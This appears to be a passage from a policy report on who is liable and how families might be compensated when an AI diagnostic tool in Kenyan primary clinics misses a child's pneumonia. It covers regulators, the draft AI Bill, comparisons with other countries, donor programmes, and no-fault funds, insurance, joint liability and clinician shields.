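Negligence claims against regulators are much harder to win. In *Smith v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), an English girl developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness linked to aspirin in children, shortly before officials issued a public warning. The High Court rejected the claim that officials should have warned parents sooner, because it regarded the timing as a policy decision. A Kenyan court could take a similar view of when to warn clinics about an AI tool.

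Many countries also protect individual officials from lawsuits over what they do in good faith. The main argument is that a regulator who fears being sued will delay everything, including tools that save lives. This argument is weaker where the patient's family has no other way to get compensation, and where the protection extends to the officials' institution. A law can protect officials' personal assets while leaving the institution liable.

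### The right to health

Article 43 of Kenya's constitution gives everyone the right to the highest attainable standard of health and forbids clinics from refusing emergency treatment. Courts can award compensation when the state violates these rights.

Josephine Majani gave birth on the floor of a public hospital in Bungoma in 2013, and staff slapped and insulted her. In 2018 the High Court found that the county and national governments had failed to resource and monitor maternal care properly, and awarded her 2.5 million shillings. The case is relevant here because the court examined the role of the governments that were supposed to supervise the staff, as well as the staff's own conduct.

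Right-to-health claims against a ministry have limits, because governments may realise the right gradually, as money allows, although Kenya's constitution requires the state to show that it lacks the resources. In 1997, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to order dialysis for a dying man because the hospital had too few machines and a rational policy for sharing them. By that reasoning, a ministry would not have to buy every clinic the best AI tool, but it would find it harder to justify encouraging clinics to use a tool when there is no system for reporting the tool's errors.

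iAfrica reports that on 6 February 2026, Kenya's High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition challenging the country's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI as a threat to rights such as privacy and equality. Even if the petition succeeds, that would not by itself establish that a missing rule caused a particular child's death.

### Who approves medical software in Kenya now

Before it produced its guideline on medical device software, the board decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so a county cannot assume that the same tool would be exempt from review today. The Star (2026) reported on 22 April that the board had published the guideline the previous week and now required makers to prove their software safe and accurate before selling it. However, *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described it as draft guidance, and *Kenya Pushes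 Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported in May that the board was still drafting its rules for AI. A county should therefore ask the board in writing whether a particular tool needs approval, and keep the answer.

The guideline covers software built into machines and software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that reads scans. Most fitness and diet apps are exempt. Tools that help diagnose or treat patients face the strictest checks. According to Ouma, their makers must supply clinical evidence, control versions, monitor performance after launch and report to the board every year. They must also be able to trace a bad result to the version and data behind it, which an investigator in variant B would need.

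Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on devices, told The Star that developers must show that they store data in Kenya and do not share it with third parties. This condition could be a serious obstacle for LLM tools. AI Consult removes patients' names before it sends notes to OpenAI's model. Removing the names might satisfy the board, or the vendor might need a model that runs on Kenyan servers.

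Software used in patient care in Kenya needs a certificate from the Digital Health Agency, according to DataGuidance's summary of the 2024 e-health regulations. *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (Kenya Gazette, 2025) also provide for testing, audits and the withdrawal of certificates. But they define the certification framework mainly in terms of whether software works reliably and securely with the national health information system. A tool could meet that standard and still miss pneumonia, so a county should not treat the certificate as evidence that the tool's advice is right.

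The same regulations could also help a family because they require organisations that control health data to log every user's actions, with times, and keep those audit logs for at least 20 years. These should show when an officer opened a record. They may not include the model's instructions, and only authorised staff can see the logs, so the family may still need a court order.

Muchangi (2025) reports that, under a five-year health agreement with the United States, Kenya should start relying on the US Food and Drug Administration's authorisation of some products, including diagnostics, by December 2026. That could speed up access to good X-ray software. It would not help with a decision-support tool that US law exempts from review, because Kenya would have no US authorisation to rely on.

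### Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill

Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kenya* confirms. The Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. That right is unlikely to help if a clinical officer made the final decision, even one who accepted the tool's advice without thinking.

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which has not become law, would add duties for both vendors and counties. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) gives its publication date as 19 February and its first reading as 2 April. The Bill now looks unlikely to pass in its present form. A Senate committee rejected it in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to Ngugi's *Senate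 Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026). On 4 December, Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026) reported that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that legislation wait for a national policy.

The draft is still worth reading, because a later one may reuse its clauses. The law firm Oraro sets them out with comments. These are the most relevant:

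| Clause | Proposed rule | Effect in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | The vendor is a provider |
| 2 | A deployer puts a system into service or uses it under its own authority | The county is a deployer |
| 25 and 26 | Health care is a high-risk sector. Providers and deployers assess risks before use, arrange human oversight and keep records for at least five years | Both the vendor and the county have these duties |
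| 32 | A qualified person must be able to override the system where its decisions may affect safety | The county needs someone who can do this |
| 34 | Public bodies, including counties, must comply | The county cannot claim an exemption |
| 35 | Using a high-risk system without the required assessment carries a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both | The county and officials who knew could face prosecution |
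| 15 | The AI Commissioner and staff are not liable for functions performed in good faith and in accordance with the Act | The family could not sue them personally for an honest, lawful decision |

A clinic network that helps build its own tool, as Penda did, could be both provider and deployer. A foreign model developer's position is less clear. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, an analysis from the University of Nairobi, argues that a developer abroad would have no obligations, even if its design choices caused a diagnostic error. But the definition of a provider does not require a Kenyan office, so a company that sells a model under its own name might fit it. Her argument is stronger on enforcement, because the proposed Commissioner's powers to inspect premises and demand records are of little use against a company whose premises and records are in California. South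 Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places duties on foreign operators whose services Koreans use, and Latif considers this a better approach.

The oversight clause resembles the EU AI Act's rule and has the same weakness in a clinic without a doctor. It requires oversight by a qualified person but leaves the details to later regulations. A clinical officer is qualified to treat patients but may not be qualified to overrule the software, and the clause would not require the county to measure how often she catches the software's errors.

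There are also drafting mistakes that a defence lawyer would notice. Clause 35 lists the offences, but its penalties refer to offences under section 34, which contains none. Clause 28 requires a "user" to provide safeguards when an automated decision seriously affects someone. Since the Bill defines users to include people affected by a system, read literally it could make the patient responsible for safeguards against the tool's decision. (Ngugi also mentions fines based on a company's turnover, which do not appear among the penalties in clause 35.)

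Clause 15 protects individuals. It does not cover the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, a county or the Commissioner's office, which clause 4 would allow others to sue. Oraro recommends that the clause should not excuse wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which is sensible because an official can be grossly careless while acting in good faith.

The largest gap for the family is compensation. The Bill gives injured people no right to claim damages, as Latif points out, so enforcement would depend on whether the Commissioner had the staff and the will to act. Any fine would go to the state. The family could complain to the Commissioner, and could argue in an ordinary negligence case that a reasonable county would have carried out the risk assessment the law required. That argument might help, but the family would still have to prove that the assessment would have saved the child.

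### Objections from the health sector

HELINA's *Kenya's Health Sector Calls for Smarter AI Regulation* (2026) presents the pan-African health informatics association's submission on the Bill. It draws on a survey of 22 people in March and April 2026, including clinicians, developers, researchers and staff of non-profits. With so few respondents, the percentages sound more precise than they are:

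- 68%, or about 15 people, opposed classing all health-care AI as high-risk
- 68% thought patients lacked adequate information and recourse
- half found the rules too burdensome for small or new Kenyan developers
- 68% thought the Bill had the right intentions but needed significant revision

These 22 people were not a random sample, and some of them develop the products that the Bill would regulate. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 84%, not necessarily 68%. The survey therefore gives a list of objections to consider, but is poor evidence of how common they are among Kenyan health workers.

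The objection to a single category is reasonable, because an appointment reminder and a diagnostic tool carry very different risks and a small developer should not have to produce the same paperwork for both. But the objection is not an argument against strict rules for the tool in the invented case, which would be high-risk under the tiered system that HELINA prefers. HELINA also asked for patients to have stronger rights to know when clinics use AI.

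### Other countries

Few countries have specific liability rules for health AI. In a WHO survey of 50 countries in its European region, published in November 2025, fewer than 10% had liability standards for it, although the region includes many wealthy countries with well-funded regulators. *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* reports that 38 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region had a national digital health strategy by 2024. But a strategy does not determine who must pay, and the review calls for clear rules on who is liable when AI-supported decisions cause harm.

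South Africa licenses the companies that make and distribute medical devices, but its regulator had not begun registering the devices themselves, as SAHPRA (2025) acknowledged, and still had not by November 2025, according to Mondaq. A vendor's licence therefore did not show that the regulator had examined the tool. Families have a fairly strong legal route against the provinces that run public hospitals. In *Oppelt* (2015), the Constitutional Court held the Western Cape health department liable after a young rugby player with a spinal injury waited too long for treatment.

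India's Supreme Court has gone further in rejecting lack of money as an excuse. In 1996 it ordered West Bengal to compensate a labourer with a head injury whom several government hospitals had turned away. The court held that the state's failure to provide emergency care violated his right to life. A family that cannot use India's consumer law because the clinic was free might rely on that reasoning, though a missed diagnosis is a less obvious violation than a refusal to treat.

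Ghana's courts have long held the state responsible for negligence in its hospitals. In *Asantekramo v Attorney-General* (1975), a woman lost an arm after an infection that followed treatment at Komfo Anokye hospital in Kumasi, and the High Court found the hospital's staff negligent without requiring her to identify who had made the mistake. That approach could help a family when a county, a vendor and a developer all blame each other, but only if the court accepted that the harm would not normally happen without negligence. This may be hard to establish when a child dies of pneumonia, because some children die of it even with good care.

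A 2013 law in Rwanda requires health professionals and facilities to have liability insurance. This insurance helps a patient's family only if the policy does not exclude errors made with AI. Clinics should check their policies now, since Rwanda is about to receive a lot of this technology.

### Donors and Horizon 1000

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. *Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the programme, says it aims to help health workers with complex guidelines and paperwork. OpenAI promises to learn openly and measure success by improvements in care.

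The announcement does not mention who would investigate a death, who would compensate a family, or what would happen to the tools after 2028. The agreements with governments may cover these points, but a family cannot rely on terms it has never seen, and a clinic needs to know them before it starts using the tools.

A donor that only provides money is hard to sue, because it neither treats the patient nor sells the product. It becomes easier to sue if it chooses the tool, sets the terms of its use or directs the clinic's staff. OpenAI, a donor to Horizon 1000, also develops AI models, so it could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective model even if a claim about its donation failed. UN agencies are even harder to hold liable, because they have immunity from national courts unless they waive it. For that reason, a US appeals court ruled in 2016 against Haitian families who blamed UN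 peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic.

Donors often have more power over the terms than the county does, and using it would cost them relatively little. At the invented insurance price used earlier for the vendor's contract ($30,000 a year for 50 clinics), covering 1,000 clinics would cost $600,000 a year, just over 1% of the $50 million. A grant could also pay for an outside investigator and require clinics to report deaths and keep the software's logs. A donor that counts only the number of clinics it has reached gives a ministry a reason to introduce the tool quickly but no reason to look for its errors.

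### Naming people before a death

Agyei proposes a lifecycle framework to fill the accountability vacuum she describes. It identifies who is responsible for a clinical AI system, from its design and purchase to its correction. It also covers monitoring, incident investigation, communication with patients and redress. She presents the framework as a proposal, not as existing law.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* suggests doing something similar by refusing permission to use a tool until its owner submits a document naming who is responsible for each task. Such a document for the invented county might look like this, though the choice of who holds each responsibility is only a suggestion.

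| Task | Suggested holder | Failure it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the record system | Vendor | In variant B, a breathing rate that never reached the model |
| Testing on local records | County, with an outside clinician | In variants A and B, green responses to missing or fast breathing rates |
| Training officers | County | In variant A, the missing breath count |
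| Routine monitoring | A named county official, using the vendor's data | In variants A and C, a pattern of blank fields or two-second dismissals |
| Reviewing incidents | Someone outside the county and the vendor | The same error in the next child |
| Suspending the tool | The county's senior health official | Further harm while the review continues |
| Telling the family | County | A mother who never learns that the clinic used AI |

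The document would keep two parties from each assuming that the other was checking. It would also give a court evidence of what each party had agreed to do, which may make parties reluctant to sign it. A vendor with a good lawyer might assign nearly every task to the county. A regulator that approves the document should therefore check that each party has the staff, data and authority to do its assigned tasks.

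Naming who is responsible does not ensure that anyone acts. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* recommends triggers that start a response even if no one has called a meeting, with different duties for the manufacturer, the organisation using the device and the regulator. Patients and clinicians would also be entitled to an answer. For example, the county might require that any green response to a recorded breathing rate above WHO's limit be sent to the vendor the same day, and that the vendor reply within a week. If earlier children had triggered such a rule, it could have revealed the fault in variant B before the child in the invented case came to the clinic.

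### The county and the ministry in variants A, B and C

As before, these answers assume that better care would probably have saved the child.

In variant A, where the breathing rate was blank, the officer was probably negligent, so the county would be vicariously liable. If she persuades the court that competent officers in busy clinics often skip the count, the vicarious claim fails, but the case against the county itself becomes stronger because it allowed a dangerous habit to spread. If the log has no breathing rate for half the young children seen with a cough in the months before the death, anyone assigned to monitor the data would have noticed. The national government bears much less responsibility, unless the ministry had received the same figures and done nothing.

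In variant B, where the tool returned green despite 52 breaths a minute, the county again answers for the officer, who did not follow the guideline he or she had. Whether the county was also careless in buying the tool depends on what a reasonable test would have found. If the tool missed the sign in 95 of 100 reruns, a handful of test cases would have exposed the fault. If the tool missed the sign in only two of 100, a county that tried 50 such cases had a 36% chance of seeing no misses, and a court should not blame the county merely because its test did not reveal the fault.

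The regulator also matters most in Variant B. If the board had approved this version, the county could argue that it had reasonably relied on the approval. The family might then challenge the approval in court, but they would struggle to win compensation for an honest mistake by the board. Their claim would be stronger if other counties had already reported the same fault and the board had left the tool in use without investigating.

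In variant C, the officer closed a correct red alert after two seconds. She was probably negligent, so the county will probably have to pay. The county may share the fault if it gave her 40 patients and dozens of trivial alerts a day. The tool's approval matters little because the tool worked. If the officer told the mother to go to hospital but the family had no way to get there, the claim against the officer is much weaker, and the county is at fault for not providing an ambulance. The family could then sue over the right to emergency treatment as well as for negligence, and the county would have to explain how it spent its transport budget.

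## Compensating the family when no fault can be proved

In each variant of the invented case, the family would need a lawyer and the clinic's records, and would wait several years for a court to decide who was at fault. If everyone had acted reasonably, or nobody could establish what would have saved the child, the family would get nothing. New Zealand and an international vaccine programme pay some injured people without proof that anyone was careless. Doctors and legal scholars have proposed other ways to share the cost of harm from medical AI.

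### Why claims fail in practice

Kenyan negligence cases can take decades. The High Court of Kenya decided *Delorie v Agah Khan Health Services Limited* (2022) more than 17 years after the claimant sued. The Standard's *Family loses 27-year-old court battle with hospital over negligence in son's death* describes a family that lost after an even longer wait. The loser in Kenya usually pays the winner's legal costs, so a family that loses its case can end up in debt.

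Families who win in court can also wait years. In June 2026, the Court of Appeal in Nairobi upheld an award of 4.35 million shillings (about $33,500 at 130 shillings to the dollar) to the parents of a nine-year-old girl who died after a misdiagnosis delayed her treatment for meningitis. Her parents had won in the High Court in 2018, according to Rware Media Services' *Medical Negligence Costs Hospital, Doctor Sh4.35 Million in Court Ruling* (2026). The Standard's *Hospital, doctor ordered to pay Sh4.35 million for misdiagnosis of child* reports that the doctor blamed omissions by hospital staff, while the hospital argued that it does not insure patients against bad outcomes. In a case involving an AI tool, a vendor and a foreign developer could each give a further account of what happened.

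Some families cannot get the evidence. A Nairobi hospital had to pay a former patient one million shillings for withholding her medical records (Wangui, *Nairobi Women's Hospital to pay patient Sh1m in records row*, 2021). A software log on a vendor's server would be even harder to get. Foreign defendants are a problem even for well-funded lawyers. The UK's Association of Personal Injury Lawyers told the country's medicines regulator that consumer protection law works poorly for AI, especially when the manufacturer is abroad (Keoghs, *The regulation of AI in healthcare*, 2026).

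### How few patients complain

Kenya's council for doctors and dentists received 94 complaints in 2023 and between 80 and 110 in each of the four years before, according to The Star (2024). By July 2026, it had received 1,919 complaints since 1997 (Atieno, 2026, *One in Three Medical Malpractice Complaints Linked to Maternity Care*). These figures exclude lawsuits, and clinical officers have a separate council.

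They also don't show how many families received money. Nation's *Doctors not held to account for causing preventable injuries and deaths* covers an earlier period, when the board had decided 915 cases, about 97% of them at the preliminary inquiry stage. Kifanya's *Resolving medical malpractice claims* criticises Kenya's disciplinary process for punishing offenders without providing for compensation. A family that wins its complaint may therefore still have to sue for compensation.

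Making it easier to sue would help some families, but the money might come from the clinics' own budgets. In South Africa, for example, Gauteng province faced more than 2,317 negligence cases and a possible bill of 18 to 21 billion rand by the end of the 2017 financial year, according to *Legal Profession and Corruption in Health Care*, a paper very hostile to the lawyers who bring such claims.

### Four alternatives

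| Scheme | Who pays | What the family must show | What the family gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fault fund | Taxpayers, donors or a levy on each use | That the care or product caused the death | A payment set by rules |
| Compulsory vendor insurance | The vendor, through premiums | The vendor's legal liability | The award, up to the policy's limit |
| Joint liability | Any liable party, which then recovers shares from the others | The liability of at least one party that can pay | The full award from that party |
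| Legal shield for clinicians | Nobody new | The liability of someone other than the clinician | Nothing extra |

Only the fund removes the need to prove fault or a defect. The other three change who pays once somebody is liable.

### New Zealand's accident scheme

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers accidental injuries of all kinds, including those caused by medical treatment. A patient must show a clear causal link between the injury and treatment given or directed by a registered health professional (ACC, 2025). The injury must not be a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment.

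In the year to June 2025, ACC decided 23,838 treatment-injury claims and accepted 17,768 of them (74.5%). It paid NZ$411.5 million on these and earlier claims. ACC decided about 250 times as many claims as the Kenyan doctors' council received complaints in 2023, though New Zealand has roughly a tenth of Kenya's population. The comparison is rough, because many New Zealand claims concern injuries too minor for anyone to take to a disciplinary body, but it suggests that many more people come forward when they don't have to accuse anyone.

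The scheme is less generous to bereaved parents than its total would imply. Rehabilitation took 45% of the money and treatment another 20%, neither of which helps a child who has died. Its death benefits are mainly a funeral grant and support for the dead person's dependants, so the parents of a 14-month-old would receive comparatively little.

It is also expensive. ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion for the whole scheme, down from NZ$7.2 billion the year before. Most of ACC's work is unrelated to medical treatment, but a Kenyan county could not run a scheme of that size.

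The effect of New Zealand's no-fault scheme on safety is unclear. Treatment-injury claims rose more than sixfold in 19 years, but this could reflect wider awareness of the scheme rather than worse care. In return for cover, New Zealanders largely give up the right to sue for compensation. They can still complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, a separate official who can investigate the care, so a family can ask for an explanation without risking its payment.

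### The COVAX vaccine programme

COVAX supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, and its compensation programme covers 92 economies, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Donors funded the programme through a charge on each dose. European Pharmaceutical Review's *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme* describes how insurers backed it.

Oxford Law Faculty's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* sets out the rules. Applying is free, but only death and permanent impairment qualify. A registered health professional must support the claim, and the vaccine or its administration must be the "most probable cause" of the injury. The payment is:

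- compensation = the country's GDP per person × 12 × a harm factor

The harm factor is 1.0 for a death and up to 1.5 for severe impairment. Kenya's GDP per person is about $2,200, so compensation for a death there would be about $26,400, whether the person was an infant or a wage earner. A claimant has to choose between the programme and the courts.

Very few people have used the programme. *Comparative analysis of fourteen COVID-19 vaccine injury compensation systems* (Chu, Chang and Ho) reports that by the end of May 2024 it had received 172 claims or inquiries, found 23 eligible and paid 16. The paper gives an approval rate of 70%, but this counts only eligible cases, and the programme paid 9% of all claims and inquiries. COVAX shipped 1.97 billion doses, according to Gavi's *COVAX Update* (2023), or more than 11 million for each claim or inquiry, although some went to countries outside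 the compensation programme. Hong Kong, with about 7.5 million people, received 1,415 applications to its own scheme.

Serious vaccine injuries are rare, and the programme excluded temporary ones. But the gap with Hong Kong is so large that many eligible families probably never heard of the programme or could not get a health professional to support their claims. With a fund for AI injuries, a mother may also not know that the clinic used AI, so the clinic would have to tell her and give her the form.

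The programme was meant to help vaccine manufacturers as well as families. Manufacturers had required governments to cover their losses from vaccine claims, and WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* lists fewer lawsuits against them among the programme's benefits. If AI companies support a similar fund to reduce lawsuits, it could weaken their incentive to fix a faulty tool.

### An untreated illness is not a side effect

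*Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie) proposes a fund for medical AI injuries, modelled on the main US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed version for people harmed while companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

The justification for vaccine injury funds applies fairly well to diagnostic AI. *Comparing No-Fault Compensation Systems for Vaccine Injury* (Fairgrieve, Borghetti and colleagues, 2023) traces one of these funds to a 1953 West German ruling on compulsory vaccination, which drew on an old rule that the state owes compensation to people who make a sacrifice for the common good. A mother at a rural clinic has little more choice about an AI tool if the county has decided to use it there and she can't reach another clinic.

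The test of causation used for vaccine injuries works poorly for missed diagnoses. A vaccine injury is usually a new illness in someone who was well, while the child in the invented case already had pneumonia when the tool failed to warn of it. A reviewer asked for the "most probable cause" of death could answer "pneumonia". A fund's reviewers would instead have to decide whether a warning would probably have saved the child, and many lawsuits fail on that same test. If the chance of survival with a warning was 49%, the family would again get nothing.

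A fund can choose an easier test of causation, which would compensate more families but cost more. Chu and colleagues found that the share of reviewed claims approved by 14 COVID-19 vaccine schemes ranged from 2.6% in the United Kingdom to 74% in Japan, and they think the causation test may be the main reason. Japan does not require strict medical proof and pays when nobody can rule out the vaccine as the cause. The UK also limits payment to severe disability. They found no clear link between a scheme's source of money and its approval rate.

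### What one cent a visit would buy

A levy of one cent per visit would raise $10,000 over a million visits. It would add 25% to the cost of the model, which was four cents per patient in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues.

That would not cover one death, since it is 38% of the $26,400 that the COVAX formula would give for Kenya and 30% of the $33,500 that the parents of the girl with meningitis won. In another case, a public maternity hospital in Nairobi delayed a woman's emergency treatment for more than 11 hours. Her baby was stillborn, and staff removed her uterus without her consent. The court awarded her 7.5 million shillings, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Nairobi Mother Awarded Ksh7.5 Million in Tragic Hospital Negligence Case*. At one cent a visit, a fund would need 5.8 million visits to pay that award.

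The levy needed depends mostly on how many deaths qualify:

- levy per visit = award × qualifying deaths per visit

| Deaths that qualify | Per million visits | Levy per visit for awards of $33,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One proven case in a million visits | 1 | 3.4 cents |
| Deaths from the invented fault used earlier, one in 20,000 visits | 50 | $1.68 |
| Every death within two weeks, at the rate in the Kenyan trial | 620 | $21 |

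The last row shows the cost of compensating families whether or not the tool caused the death. It includes all six deaths in the trial, though reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Paying even $500 for each would cost 31 cents per visit, nearly eight times what the model costs.

Nobody knows how many deaths a year such a tool causes or fails to prevent. By the rule of three, the trial's results are consistent with a rate of serious harm as high as about 640 cases per million patients. A fund would therefore have to base its first levy on a guess and adjust it as claims came in.

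A small fund would also be unstable. If qualifying deaths averaged one a year and the fund collected enough for one award, there would be two or more deaths in about 26% of years. Pooling contributions from many clinics would make it more stable. At one cent a visit, the 1,000 clinics in the OpenAI and Gates Foundation programme, with 12,000 visits each a year, would raise $120,000 annually, enough for three awards of $33,500 before administrative costs.

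A flat levy gives vendors no reason to improve, because careful and careless vendors pay the same. The fund could charge more for tools with more accepted claims, but there would be so few deaths that differences in the number of claims would be mostly luck. It would do better to pay the family first and then sue the vendor whenever the log contains signs of a defect in the tool. The fund could afford to hire experts and rerun the tool, which a single family could not.

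### Compulsory insurance for vendors

Since 2019, Kenya has required doctors and dentists to take out professional indemnity insurance every year, according to their council (KMPDC, 2020). A similar rule could bar clinics from using an AI diagnostic tool unless its vendor was insured for deaths and injuries in Kenya. The rule would effectively apply to foreign vendors too, because they could not sell to clinics without this insurance.

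Insurance can cover compensation that the vendor can't afford, but the family must still prove its case. The insurer will probably pay for a good defence lawyer, so a weak claim may become harder to win. The family would benefit most if the law let it claim directly from the insurer and required the policy to cover the AI's errors.

Insurers could make tools safer by refusing to cover a vendor that had not tested its software on young children, or by raising a vendor's premium after an untested update. To do this, they need data from monitoring products after launch, and without it they can only guess at the premium. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that AdvaMed, the US trade group for device makers, opposes such monitoring when it adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

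Insurance also makes a quiet settlement more likely. The family gets its money sooner, but if it has to promise silence in return, other clinics may never learn about the fault.

### Joint liability

Kenyan courts already use joint liability. In June 2025, the High Court in Nairobi held a hospital and a consultant jointly liable for injuries from a hysterectomy and related procedures and awarded the patient damages equivalent to 21.6 million rand, according to the law firm Deneys. She could collect the whole sum from either of them.

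Suppose a court awards $33,500 for the child's death and divides the fault equally between the county and the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, joint liability makes the county pay the full amount instead of $16,750. This helps the family, but the county pays for a fault it may have had no power to fix. The county therefore has a reason to check a vendor's finances before signing a contract.

Some scholars would make everyone in the supply chain liable without proof that any of them did wrong. This would help a family that knows the tool failed but not which company's part caused the failure. Each company would also have a reason to check the others' work. Sie objects that this misuses tort law, which exists for people whose rights someone has violated. If nobody breached a duty, he argues, the family has suffered a misfortune that a fund should compensate.

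A further, practical objection is that a developer earning four cents a visit might stop selling to Kenyan clinics rather than accept unlimited liability for every vendor's instructions. If the tool saves more children than it fails, withdrawing it would lead to more deaths.

### A shield for clinicians

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of a particular product would be responsible for that product's harmful errors.

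A clinical officer has a stronger case for a liability shield than most US doctors do, because her employer chose the tool and she may have no way to check what data the model received. The association gives the example of advice that looks plausible but is based on incomplete laboratory results.

For the family, though, a liability shield on its own means they can't sue the officer. It could also block a claim against the county, which is vicariously liable only if the officer was negligent. A Kenyan law would need to state that the employer still pays when the shield protects the employee.

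The words "as intended" also need careful definition. In variant B, if accepting the tool's green check mark counts as using it as intended, the officer has a complete defence even though her own notes record fast breathing. Like the Shenzhen hospital's policy, that defence would reward staff for agreeing with the tool. A better rule would protect an officer who examined the patient, recorded the findings and had a reason for her decision, whether or not she followed the tool's advice.

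Protecting the officer from personal liability could help the family get an explanation. An officer who fears losing her savings may refuse to talk, so the law could require her to give investigators a full account in return for this protection.

### Paying without burying the death

A fund for AI injuries alone would treat similar families differently. It would pay nothing in variant C, where the tool gave the right warning, or for a child who died after the same mistake in a clinic without AI. France avoided this kind of boundary by making its vaccine scheme part of a wider one for medical accidents. Chu and colleagues report that countries with broad medical schemes approve a higher share of claims than the median, although Denmark, at 11%, is an exception in their table. A broad scheme is fairer, but it costs far more than a levy on software could raise.

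A health ministry with little money could begin with a narrow group of cases. The fund might pay when a young child dies and the tool gave no warning, even though the record showed a danger sign or lacked a basic measurement such as the breathing rate. Reviewers would approve payment unless they were sure a warning would not have helped. This would cover variants A and B but not variant C, where the family has a stronger claim against the officer and county.

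The choice of evidence matters because vendors design the records that reviewers will read. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, calls this "algorithmic defensive design" and concludes that no single liability rule suits every case. A vendor could, for example, add "refer if concerned" to every green response and later call it a warning. The fund should therefore define a warning as a red alert that names the danger sign.

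It should also have to give the family a written account of what the officer recorded, what the tool displayed and what has changed since, and send a copy to the regulator. The family should receive that account before deciding whether to accept the money or go to court.
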